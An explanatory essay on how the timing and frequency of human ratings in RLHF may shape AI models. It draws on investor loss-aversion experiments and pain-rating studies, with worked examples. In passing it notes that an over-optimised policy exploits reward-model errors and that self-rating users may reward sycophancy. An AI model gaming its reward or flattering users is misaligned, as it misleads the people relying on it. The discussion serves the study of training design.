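# How the timing and frequency of human feedback affect what AI models learn

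## How is a model trained on human feedback, and where does time enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that they can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is clear, tactful or useful. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of leading chatbots still use it. Developers must decide when people give ratings, how often they give them and how much of the model's behaviour each rating covers. Research on investors suggests that these decisions can affect what the model learns, because people who check their results more often make different choices, and a model trained on ratings learns from its raters' choices.

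### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its outputs and use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs receive higher scores. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy, a general term for the rule a system uses to choose its next action or reply.

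The person who supplies the judgement, the rater, usually compares replies instead of marking them one by one. A typical task shows one prompt with two replies and asks which is better. To get from such choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

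P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

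Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices by lowering the average penalty across comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The formula has no term for time, so a choice made two seconds after reading a reply counts the same as one made two weeks later, once the advice has worked or failed.

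For the final step, many early projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and small updates make the replies that scored better than expected more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Developers also keep the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised too strongly for the score learns to exploit the proxy's errors.

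RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released used comparisons on roughly 100,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million preference pairs. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds of training, and much of the added computation goes into reinforcement learning, including on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Human judgement matters most on tasks without such a check.

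### Rewards that arrive later

Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of actions, in games or robot control for example, and there time enters openly. The learner tries to maximise the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the learner values later reward. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth nothing now with a discount factor of 0, about 0.35 with 0.9, and about 0.90 with 0.99. The difference between 0.9 and 0.99 is enough to reverse a decision. Given a choice between 1 point now and 2 points in ten steps, a learner with a factor of 0.9 takes the single point because it values the later two at only about 0.70, while a learner with a factor of 0.99 values them at about 1.81 and waits. A learner with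 a factor of 0, which is trained to maximise only immediate reward, is called a myopic learner.

The discount factor sets how much a late reward counts. Working out which earlier action earned that reward is a separate problem, called credit assignment. If a user gives up on a conversation after ten replies, the cause may be that the model misread the question in its second reply, but a single bad rating at the end doesn't show this. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, names credit assignment as a common difficulty when rewards are sparse, and one that human teachers can help with. A rating after every reply would make the faulty reply easier to find, which is the plainest argument for frequent feedback.

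Standard RLHF for chatbots avoids most of this by using short episodes. Lambert explains that each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The reward model scores the reply as a whole, and the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1 within the episode, so that all the words in the reply count as parts of a single action.

Even with a discount factor of 1, which gives later rewards the same weight as immediate ones, the return excludes anything the user says or does after the reply, because the episode ends there. A policy trained this way is therefore myopic across a conversation, and the future can influence it only through the rater's judgement of the reply. Developers can instead treat the whole conversation as one episode, where each turn is one reply by the model. They then have to choose a discount factor between turns, and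 that choice affects what the policy learns.

### Five choices that are easy to confuse

"Immediate" or "frequent" feedback can mean several things. Feedback timing is how long after the behaviour a rater gives a rating, and whether the consequences have happened by then. Feedback frequency is the number of ratings over a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of steps or turns. Feedback granularity is how much behaviour one rating covers, which can be less than a full reply. For example, process reward models learn from a label on each step of a worked solution, whereas outcome reward models learn only from whether the final answer was right. The rater horizon is how far into the future a rater looks when judging. It is separate from the discount factor, a setting in the learning algorithm that determines how much later rewards count and that raters never see.

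Suppose a student with an exam in two weeks asks a chatbot whether rereading the textbook is a good way to revise. The chatbot says yes and draws up a timetable. She asks for a summary of chapter three and gets one. Then she asks if she is on track, and the chatbot assures her that she is. In the table's starting case, she rates each of the three replies from 1 to 5 as soon as she has read it, based on how much she thinks it will help her in the exam. Every other row changes only one thing from this case.

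| What changes | When she rates | Number of ratings | Each rating covers | She looks ahead to | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | After each reply | 3 | One reply | The exam | 0 |
| Feedback timing | After the exam | 3 | One reply | The exam | 0 |
| Feedback frequency | After the last reply | 1 | One reply | The exam | 0 |
| Feedback granularity | After each reply | 3 | The conversation so far | The exam | 0 |
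| Rater horizon | After each reply | 3 | One reply | Nothing beyond the reply | 0 |
| Discount factor | After each reply | 3 | One reply | The exam | 0.9 |

Readers are most likely to confuse timing with horizon. In the first two rows, the student cares about her exam both times, but before it she has to predict the result, and afterwards she knows it. A rating given at the end of a reply or interaction, before anyone knows the consequences, is immediate feedback, while a rating given after seeing real or simulated consequences is hindsight feedback.

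Forecasting may be hard even within a single conversation. For *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), two annotators compared 160 pairs of replies for each of two tasks, emotional support and persuading people to donate. The dataset already had labels that accounted for how the dialogue later developed. Where the annotators disagreed with those labels, they had often called a tie. A plausible guess is that they could not anticipate where the conversation was heading.

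The discount factor can change which opening reply training favours. Suppose the student rates the three replies 5, 3 and 1 as her confidence fades. In a blunter version of the conversation, the chatbot opens by telling her to put the book away and try old exam papers, and her ratings are 3, 4 and 5. With a discount factor of 0, the agreeable opening is worth 5 and the blunt one 3, so training favours the agreeable opening. With the same ratings and a factor of 0.9, they are worth 8.51 and 10.65, so training favours the blunt one.

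In real projects, developers seldom change only one of these choices. Replacing separate scores for three replies with one score for the whole conversation makes feedback less frequent and coarser, and it delays the rating of the first reply. If the resulting model behaves differently, comparing the two models alone cannot show which change caused the difference. The research vocabulary only partly covers these choices. Metz and colleagues classify human feedback along nine dimensions, including temporal granularity, which runs from a single state or action through segments and episodes to the agent's entire behaviour. The nine do not include the delay before a rating or the rater's horizon.

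### How developers collect ratings of conversations

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that open training recipes still consist mainly of single-turn data, meaning one prompt and one reply. Long exchanges are expensive to collect by hand, and simulating users has its own difficulties. Less is public about what commercial laboratories do. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

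When developers do work with conversations, they normally ask for a preference on the final reply only. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from the chip company NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons and an average of 3.5 turns of context. Three to five people independently compare two versions of the last reply and say how much better one is than the other. These raters took no part in the conversations they judge. The prompts come from collections of real chats, and AI models wrote the earlier replies.

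*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, explains that its multi-turn pairs differ only in the last reply so that nobody has to weigh a better second reply against a worse fourth one. This makes each comparison simpler but leaves out any judgement of how the replies work together.

Other projects ask for a preference at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this design at Meta to build the dataset of 233,319 comparisons in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Annotators in five countries wrote every prompt after the first and chose among four replies at each turn, for two to four turns. In PRISM, an earlier dataset they discuss, all the candidate replies after the first turn come from the model whose reply the person preferred in that turn.

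Continuing from the favourite reply keeps the conversation natural, but the data then can't show how it would have gone after a rejected one. If a reply that pleased less at the first turn would have led to a better conversation by the fourth, the data won't show that advantage.

Developers commonly split conversations up again before training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, describes turning a conversation with n replies into n separate preference samples, each with the full history up to that point. The preferred replies come from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model, with no human choosing between them. Human ratings can be split the same way. Each reply is then still a separate episode, and the rating of the second reply does not affect how the first is scored, so more frequent ratings do not by themselves teach a model to consider how a reply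 affects later ones.

Ratings of whole conversations are rarer. In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had raters score individual turns of conversations that mix text and images, then score each whole conversation on criteria such as awareness of context and completeness. They contrast this with the usual approach, in which a model receives feedback immediately after answering a single prompt.

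Public voting sites fall somewhere in between. On Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison service run by the French government, users send a prompt to two anonymous models, may continue for several turns, and then vote. The dataset records the turn at which each reaction occurred, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) keeps only the last decisive reaction in each conversation. The user may have been judging the latest reply or the whole conversation up to that point, and the dataset doesn't show which. In either case, the user reacted before having much chance to act on the advice.

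Commercial chatbots also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies during everyday use. Because users decide when to give this feedback, how often they give it is also informative. Metz and colleagues advise developers to consider this frequency, since users tend to rate only very good or very bad replies.

Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies, a question he traces to John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO. People who judge answers to their own questions may reward sycophancy, which is flattery of the user or unjustified agreement with them. A separate rater would reduce that risk. But waiting for an outsider to pick each reply would hold up a live conversation, so developers who want ratings at every turn mostly have to get them from the user.

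## Do people choose worse when they check results more often?

The idea that frequent feedback can distort decisions began as an answer to a puzzle about stock market investors. Since 1926, American shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation, while short-term government debt had returned less than 1%. In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) asked why anyone would hold anything but shares.

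Shares are risky, but people's dislike of risk seems too weak to explain the gap in returns. Economists measure this dislike with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which earlier estimates put near 1. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had calculated that it would have to exceed 30 to explain the gap. A person with a coefficient of 30 who faced an even chance of having $100,000 or $50,000 to spend would accept a certain $51,209 instead, and few people are that cautious.

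Benartzi and Thaler proposed that the same caution comes from two common tendencies, loss aversion and checking results often, even when saving for something decades away. Loss aversion means feeling a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, about twice as strongly in the estimates they cite. They called the combination myopic loss aversion.

### Why a gamble looks better when the results are added up

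The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, like a coin flip. The colleague refused, because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would happily take a hundred such bets. Both answers fit someone who counts each dollar lost as 2.5 dollars and looks only at the total. To him, a single flip is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

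Two flips can end in two wins (+400), one of each (+100) or two losses (−200). If he judges them together, they are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

If he sees only the total after two flips, one win and one loss leave him $100 ahead, and he doesn't count the loss. The same two flips are worth −50 to him if he watches the coin and reacts to each flip separately. The chance of ending behind is one in two for a single flip, one in four for two flips, and less than one in 2,000 for a hundred.

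Share prices tend to rise over long periods but fall in many short ones, so an investor who looks more often sees more losses. In the theory, how cautiously someone invests depends on their evaluation period, the time over which they add up gains and losses before reacting. This can be much shorter than the time until they need the money. Someone saving for retirement in 30 years who reacts to each quarterly statement has an evaluation period of three months, and the theory predicts that they will invest about as cautiously as someone who needs the money in three months.

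Benartzi and Thaler drew thousands of random samples from American monthly returns between 1926 and 1990 to find out how short the evaluation period would have to be, counting losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Shares and bonds were about equally attractive to an investor who evaluated once a year. That investor would do best with roughly half the money in each, which is close to what many American university staff chose for their pensions. Investors who evaluated yearly would demand the extra 6.5% a year that shares had paid over bonds. They would accept 4.65% if they evaluated every two years, and 1.4% if they evaluated every twenty. Benartzi and Thaler call the 5.1-point difference between the yearly and twenty-year figures "the price of excessive vigilance".

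These calculations show that the theory could explain the puzzle. But Benartzi and Thaler inferred the evaluation period from the returns, and did not observe how often anyone checked their investments. A year is plausible, since people file taxes and receive their fullest investment reports annually. Other theories might fit the same history, though, and only an experiment could show whether checking more often makes people take less risk.

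### Experiments on students and traders

In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues had 80 students divide a portfolio between two funds over 200 periods. The students had to learn how each fund behaved from its results. One fund resembled bonds, never losing money and gaining about 0.25% per period. The other resembled shares, with an average gain of 1% and a standard deviation of 3.54 percentage points, so it lost money in about 39% of periods. Its chance of a loss was about 21% over eight periods and about 4% over forty. Some students chose and saw results every period, some every eight periods and some every forty. Those with the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money.

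The experiment also tested whether losses caused the caution. Another group saw results every period, but with ten percentage points added to every return, which removed the losses and left the ups and downs as large as before. These students put only 27.6% of their final portfolio into the bond fund. If they simply disliked variation, they should have stayed cautious and put more into it.

An undergraduate thesis, *Myopic Loss Aversion in Investment Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 53 students and found very similar averages in most conditions. After the 200 periods, students made a final choice that would apply for another 400. Those who had seen every result put 63% into bonds, compared with 31% for those who had seen only ten-period averages. Over 400 periods, the share fund had about a one in 8,000 chance of doing worse than the bond fund.

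The thesis also raises the good objection that poor memory could explain some of the caution that the theory attributes to losses. Students who see every result have to remember twenty figures, ten for each fund, to work out the averages that the other group receives. The check on losses also gave a weaker result. With five points added to each return, which still left a few losses, students put 51% into bonds, down from 63%. In groups of 18 and 19, that drop could easily be chance.

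Most later laboratory work copies a simpler experiment that Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published in 1997 (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024, *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*). In each of nine rounds, participants receive some money and decide how much of it to bet. The bet has a one-third chance of gaining 250% and a two-thirds chance of losing the whole stake, so it gains about 17% on average. Half the participants bet and see the outcome one round at a time. The other half choose a bet for three rounds at once, then see all three outcomes together.

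A person who stakes the same amount each round will lose two rounds out of three on average. One win more than covers two losses, so over a block of three rounds the person ends up behind only if all three bets fail, which happens about 30% of the time. As the theory predicts, people who bet in blocks stake more. Participants know the odds from the start, so poor memory for past results can't explain the difference.

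*Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) reports that people in laboratory experiments generally put 30% to 80% more into the risky option when they get feedback less often. For their own experiment, outside the laboratory, the researchers invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform without telling them that it was also a study. Each trader managed a notional £1 million and kept 0.2% of any profit as credit, which averaged about £1,010 over two weeks. They could buy or sell a single fund, linked to the US dollar, whenever they liked. Half the traders saw the price update every second, and the other half saw it update every four hours.

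In the last fifth of the experiment, traders whose prices updated every four hours held 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4% for traders whose prices updated every second. The group with fewer updates made an average notional profit of about £616,000, 53% more than the other group's £402,000. Years of trading experience made no clear difference to the effect.

The profit figure calls for some caution. Larson and colleagues built the fund to rise by making each upward movement count 2.5% more than a downward one. They expected it to gain about 17% in two weeks, but the average gain was 236% because of one exceptional week, so anyone who held more of the fund was likely to do very well. In both groups, the average profit was also higher than the profit of the trader at the 90th percentile, so a few traders with very large profits raised the averages.

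The difference in holdings is better evidence for the theory, though it became clear only in the last three days. Larson and colleagues attribute the delay to the time traders needed to learn how the fund behaved. Their analysis covers 151 of the 342 people who signed up, because many of the others never logged in or never traded.

### Does the effect survive in more realistic conditions?

Some people in finance applied the early results. Larson and colleagues write that Bank Hapoalim, Israel's largest manager of mutual funds, began to report fund performance every three months instead of every month so that occasional falls would not scare investors. This assumes that people with ordinary investments behave like laboratory subjects who face a two-thirds chance of losing their stake.

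Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, tested that assumption on 597 American adults. Each had $325 to divide among four real mutual funds for a year and would receive whatever the investment was worth at the end. The researchers paid half to look at their returns every week and the other half every six months. Everyone could move money between the funds at any time.

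Viewing returns less often did not raise the share of money that people put into stock funds. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about two to four percentage points, depending on the treatment. Participants did not ignore the information. Those in the weekly group looked at 87% of the returns they were paid to view, and people who saw graphs of past returns before investing put 11 to 12 percentage points more into stocks than people who saw none. The study ran through the 2008 financial crisis, but 94% of participants had made their first choices by mid-July, two months before the crash.

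Beshears and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2013 to find the reason. They first ran the Gneezy and Potters bet in a one-hour session and got the usual effect. They then shrank the outcomes to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, keeping the number of dollars at risk the same, and the effect disappeared. It also disappeared with the original all-or-nothing bet when people waited for their results. One group saw an outcome each week for three weeks, and the other saw only the total at the end.

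The result with the delay is hard to explain, since people would still see the same number of losses. One clue may be that, in experiments with known odds, people who will see every round bet less even in the first one, before they have lost anything. They seem to anticipate how it will feel to watch the losses. Perhaps people picture a loss less vividly when it is a week away, though the delay experiment did not test this.

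Schwaiger and colleagues suspected that the effects were missing simply because most earlier studies had too few participants to detect a weak one. They recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each student played one of six versions of the betting task, either round by round or in blocks of three rounds. Those who played in blocks bet more in all six versions. The table gives each difference in standard deviations so that the versions can be compared.

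| Possible outcomes | Rounds | Are winnings carried forward? | Extra betting in blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% (original) | 9 | No | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 0.42 |

The fifth version matches a condition in which Beshears and colleagues found no effect. In the last version, which is the closest to real investing, students who played in blocks bet 12 percentage points more of their balance. Milder outcomes therefore seem to weaken the effect without removing it, so a smaller study could easily miss it.

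This does not overturn Beshears and colleagues' other findings. The students typically finished in ten minutes, so the new experiment did not test what happens when people wait days or weeks for results. Having too few participants probably doesn't explain the year-long study's result either, since that study could rule out all but small effects. Details of the bet may also matter more than the theory suggests. In earlier work that Schwaiger and colleagues discuss, the effect did not appear when winning and losing were equally likely, and on a site for paid online tasks it appeared only among the more attentive workers.

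### Looking more often and choosing more often

People who place bets for three rounds at a time see results less often and have fewer chances to change their bets. Most experiments vary both at once, a flaw that Charles Bellemare and colleagues pointed out in 2005. Committing to a bet for three rounds could make people think further ahead even if they saw each result immediately.

| Experiment | Results seen | Chances to change the choice | Effect of frequent feedback |
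|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and colleagues | Every period, or every 8 or 40 | Same as results | Less risk |
| Gneezy and Potters | Every round, or every 3 | Same as results | Less risk |
| Schwaiger and colleagues | Every round, or every 3 | Same as results | Less risk |
| Larson and colleagues | Every second, or every 4 hours | Any time for everyone | Less risk |
| Beshears and colleagues, year-long study | Every week, or every 6 months | Any time for everyone | None found |

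Only the last two experiments in the table vary feedback alone, and their results conflict. The experiments also differ in almost every other way. The traders watched one fast-moving fund for two weeks, while the other participants held ordinary mutual funds for a year. Seeing more losses is evidently enough to make people cautious in some settings, but the two studies don't show which of these differences matters.

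In the experiment by Schwaiger and colleagues, students who bet in blocks saw the outcome of each round, three at a time. By the end, they had as much information as the students who bet round by round. The two conditions differed in how the outcomes were grouped on the screen and how long each choice lasted.

In an experiment by Charness and Gneezy, participants were willing to pay for more freedom to adjust their investment, but invested less when they had it. Lee and Veld-Merkoulova (2016), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and Stock Investments*, surveyed private investors and found the predicted caution most clearly among those who both checked and traded often. The survey can't show whether frequent checking makes investors cautious, because nervous investors may check more often in the first place.

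### Is loss aversion really the cause?

Researchers disagree about how strong loss aversion is, and some doubt that it is a general trait. Critics point to experiments with small and moderate stakes in which people did not weigh losses more than gains. People tend to avoid risk when they could lose several hundred dollars, but an ordinary dislike of large changes in wealth would also explain that.

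The theory's predictions depend on the size of the loss weight. Schwaiger and colleagues scored the Gneezy and Potters bet with a weight of 1.6, in line with recent estimates. For a stake of 100, a single round scored −2.2 and a block of three scored +4.3, so a person with this weight would refuse the single round and accept the block. With the older estimate of 2.25, the person would refuse both but dislike the block less.

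The experiment in which Thaler and colleagues added ten points to every return is the most direct evidence that losses matter, because variation alone could not have produced its result. But the effect of grouping could have several causes, which may include loss aversion, poor memory for past results, and the longer view people take when a choice will bind them for some time. The finding that people bet more in blocks would hold even if loss aversion explained only a small part of it.

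### When are lower earnings a mistake?

The students with frequent feedback earned less, but this alone doesn't show that they chose badly. People who dislike risk may sensibly accept lower average earnings in return for steadier ones, as they do when they buy insurance.

A long horizon is not necessarily a reason to hold more shares. In 1969, Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson separately showed that if past returns do not help to predict future ones, a wide class of risk-averse investors should hold the same proportion of shares at 35 as at 64. Many people think that someone with 30 years to go should hold more because shares nearly always outperform over 30 years. A longer period does make it less likely that shares will fall behind, but it also allows larger losses when they do.

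Samuelson thought his colleague was wrong to accept the hundred bets. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single flip whatever his wealth. After 99 flips, he would want to refuse the last one. Knowing this, he should treat the 99th as the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Samuelson proved that nobody who follows the standard theory of rational choice can refuse one bet at every relevant level of wealth and still accept the series. The proof doesn't establish which of the two answers should change.

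Merton's work includes a formula that helps to judge the students' choices. The best proportion to hold in a risky fund is roughly its average advantage over the safe fund, divided by the variance of its returns and by the investor's coefficient of risk aversion. For the two funds in the student experiments, this gives

0.0075 / (0.0354² × coefficient) ≈ 6 / coefficient

Anyone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 6 or less should put everything into the share fund. In the thesis experiment, students who had seen every result put 37% into it, which implies a coefficient of about 16. Those who had seen averages put in 69%, which implies a coefficient of about 9. Both coefficients are high if the usual figure is near 1, but an unusually cautious person could choose either portfolio without making an error.

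The difference between the groups is harder to justify. People were assigned to groups at random, and everyone faced the same 400 periods. Unless the groups had learned different things about the funds, at least one of them was choosing a portfolio that did not suit its members. We can't tell which one from the experiment, but shares were very unlikely to do worse than bonds, which suggests it was the group that held mostly bonds.

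People also seem to misjudge repeated gambles. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler offered people several plays of a gamble. Many refused, then accepted the same gamble once they saw how likely each total was, so they had probably misjudged what repeated plays would add up to. The same study found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns. Beshears and colleagues later found the same for American stocks. But long-term figures made people invest less in international stocks, and the total they put into stocks did not change.

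Most of these experiments leave out the best reason for checking results, which is to find out whether something has changed. In the betting tasks, the odds stay fixed and participants know them, so the last outcome doesn't help them make the next decision. An investor whose fund has begun to fail, or a shopkeeper whose customers have stopped coming, would benefit from finding out early.

### When someone else is judging

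So far, the people receiving feedback have also been the ones who gain or lose, but a manager who reports to others is in a different position. Benartzi and Thaler note that a pension fund can last as long as the company behind it, but the person running it must report regularly on its returns and will not hold the job forever. They suggest this is one reason company pension funds commonly held only about 60% of their money in shares. A manager who might be dismissed after one bad year has good reason to avoid one, even without a special dislike of losses. The cost then falls mainly on the company's shareholders.

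University endowments can have a more practical reason for caution. Many universities spend a fixed percentage of the endowment's average value over the last few years, usually five years or fewer. A long fall in the market forces them to cut programmes, even if prices later recover. Benartzi and Thaler used these cases to explain what institutions hold, but did not test whether less frequent reporting would change those holdings.

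Frequent feedback can also hurt performance in tasks where loss aversion plays little part. *Is Timely Information Always Better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four experiments in which people decided how much stock to order while demand varied at random. People who received feedback more often did worse because they paid too much attention to the latest figures and compared too little across periods. When demand varies at random, a shopkeeper who orders more after every busy day and less after every quiet one is reacting to chance. In the investment experiments, by contrast, frequent feedback led to caution. Because demand in the stock-ordering experiments varied only at random, we can infer little from them about how people would do when demand had really shifted.

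Larger-scale evidence comes from company reporting, and it is mixed. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, when many had to start reporting more often. Investment fell at the companies that had to make this change compared with others, which fits the worry that managers cut long-term spending to protect the next set of results.

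Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found no clear change in how much British companies invested, either when Britain introduced quarterly reports in 2007 or when it dropped the requirement in 2014. The British rule was a weaker test of frequent reporting, though, because companies could meet it with a written update containing few figures. Investment is also only a rough sign of short-term thinking, since some of the projects that managers drop may have been bad ones.

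### Where the effect holds

The evidence is strongest for short sessions in which people repeatedly face a bet that makes money on average. In these sessions, people who choose and see results in blocks of rounds take more risk than people who do so one round at a time, and the large study by Schwaiger and colleagues makes it unlikely that small samples explain the difference. The best available experiments find no effect when results take weeks to arrive or when people hold ordinary funds for a year. It is still unclear whether seeing results less often is enough to produce the effect when there is no limit on changing one's choice.

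Avoiding risk lowers earnings only if the risk would have paid off, as it did by design in most of these experiments. If the traders' fund had been designed to fall, the group that checked every second would have done better. The people in these studies also had money or a job at stake, which people rating an AI's replies usually don't, so the results may not apply to raters.

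## Would the same effect appear when people rate an AI turn by turn?

The same effect could appear if raters react more strongly to a disappointing reply than to one that exceeds their expectations by the same amount, and developers add up the ratings. Turn-by-turn ratings can also favour the worse conversation for reasons unrelated to loss aversion, which need different remedies.

### A made-up example

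Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to plan a week of dinners. In conversation A, the chatbot first asks about her allergies and budget. She finds the question mildly annoying and scores it −1, then scores the plan +3 because it fits her well. In conversation B, the chatbot guesses at a plan, then guesses again when she asks for something different. Both plans are passable, and she scores each +0.5. Conversation A is better overall, with a total of 2 points to conversation B's 1.

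Now suppose she feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains and reacts to each reply separately. Conversation A is then worth −2.25 + 3 = 0.75, and conversation B is still worth 1, so she prefers B. If she gives one score to each whole conversation, the annoyance and the benefit are added together before she reacts, and A scores higher, 2 to 1. Samuelson's colleague did the same when he judged a hundred bets by their total. When she reacts to each reply separately, she prefers B only if her loss weight is above 2. With the more recent estimate of 1.6, A would still score higher, 1.4 to 1.

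A myopic learner, with a discount factor of 0, picks B even if the user isn't loss averse, because it compares only the opening replies (−1 for A, +0.5 for B) and leaves out A's later +3. If the user weighs gains and losses equally, the learner picks A only when its discount factor is above 0.6.

She may also not know yet how good the plan is. Suppose she would score it +3 after a week of cooking from it, but only +1 when she first reads it. Conversation A then totals 0 and B totals 1, even if she weighs gains and losses equally and the learner does not discount later rewards.

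| Cause | A | B | Needs loss aversion? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | | |
| The rater overweights small setbacks | 0.75 | 1 | Yes | Rate the whole conversation, or give negative scores less weight |
| The rater cannot yet see the benefit | 0 | 1 | No | Rate after using the plan |
| The learner ignores later reward | −1 | 0.5 | No | Raise the discount factor |

A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Raising the discount factor to 1 doesn't help with a loss-averse rater, because A still scores only 0.75. A single score at the end of the conversation would solve the myopic learner's problem, because it covers both replies, but the user would give it before cooking any of the dinners. If she waited a week, she would know how good the plan is, but A would lose again if she scored the replies separately and still resented the question. So a developer who knows only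 that a chatbot asks too few questions can't tell which remedy to try.

### How raters differ from investors

A hired rater may not feel a disappointing reply as a loss, because it takes nothing from them, whereas an investor loses money when a fund falls. The comparison with investors works better for users rating their own conversations, since a disappointing reply annoys them and wastes their time.

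Loss aversion also needs a zero point that separates losses from gains. For an investor this is often the amount she started with. For a rater it depends on what she expected, so a reply that scores 2 out of 5 could be a small gain or a loss. If the user in the example had expected less, so that every reply felt one point better, the replies in A would score 0 and 4 and those in B would score 1.5 each. There would be no losses to overweight, and A would win by 4 to 3. Thaler and colleagues removed losses in the same way when they added ten percentage points to every return.

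In RLHF for language models, raters mostly compare two replies instead of scoring one. Metz and colleagues consider such comparisons a very limited way to give feedback. Loss aversion can strengthen a person's preference between two replies but not reverse it, because the clarifying question is worse than the guess at any loss weight. In the example, the gap between the two opening replies grows from 1.5 to 2.75, which raises the probability that she chooses the guess from 82% to 94% under the Bradley-Terry model.

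Comparing replies creates another problem for conversation A. Raters would normally compare the well-fitted plan only with other plans that could follow the clarifying question, not with the second guess in B. The Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences between the replies being compared, so it can't establish that the plan in A is worth 2.5 points more than the second guess in B. Adding up the reward model's scores may therefore fail to favour A, even with a discount factor of 1.

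Raters also don't choose what the model does next. An investor who dislikes a loss can sell, but a rater's reaction affects the model only after developers combine it with many others and train on them. People in the betting experiments were deciding whether to take a risk, which someone rating a finished reply doesn't do. The evidence about how investors behave therefore doesn't apply to raters, although the arithmetic of adding up small losses still applies to their ratings.

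### Does rating more often change the ratings?

The closest evidence comes from research on pain. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, squeezed one finger of each of 40 volunteers in a vise, varying the pressure for 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial, the volunteers rated the overall pain. In half the trials, they also moved a cursor throughout to show how much it hurt at each moment.

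When volunteers rated pain only at the end, they judged steadily rising pain to be 10.6 points worse than steadily falling pain, on a scale where one standard deviation is 10 points. When they also rated it throughout, the difference shrank to 3.8 points. Ariely concluded that the running ratings had pulled their overall judgement towards the average. More frequent rating therefore changed the overall judgement by making people pay less attention to the ending, which is a different effect from the caution of investors.

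Ariely did not train a model on the ratings. A direct test of the analogy would vary only how often people rate the same conversations, then train a separate model on each set of ratings. None of the studies cited here did this.

### Ratings of whole conversations have their own distortions

One score for a whole conversation would stop small setbacks from counting separately, but people are not good at judging the total of an experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 men to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. Most of them still found the extra half-minute unpleasant, but 22 of the 32 chose the longer trial when asked which they would repeat.

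Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. They also describe an earlier study in which people read another person's discomfort scores, taken every five minutes. People thought the series 2, 5, 8 was worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the longer series contains all the discomfort of the shorter one. The average of the peak and the end is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one.

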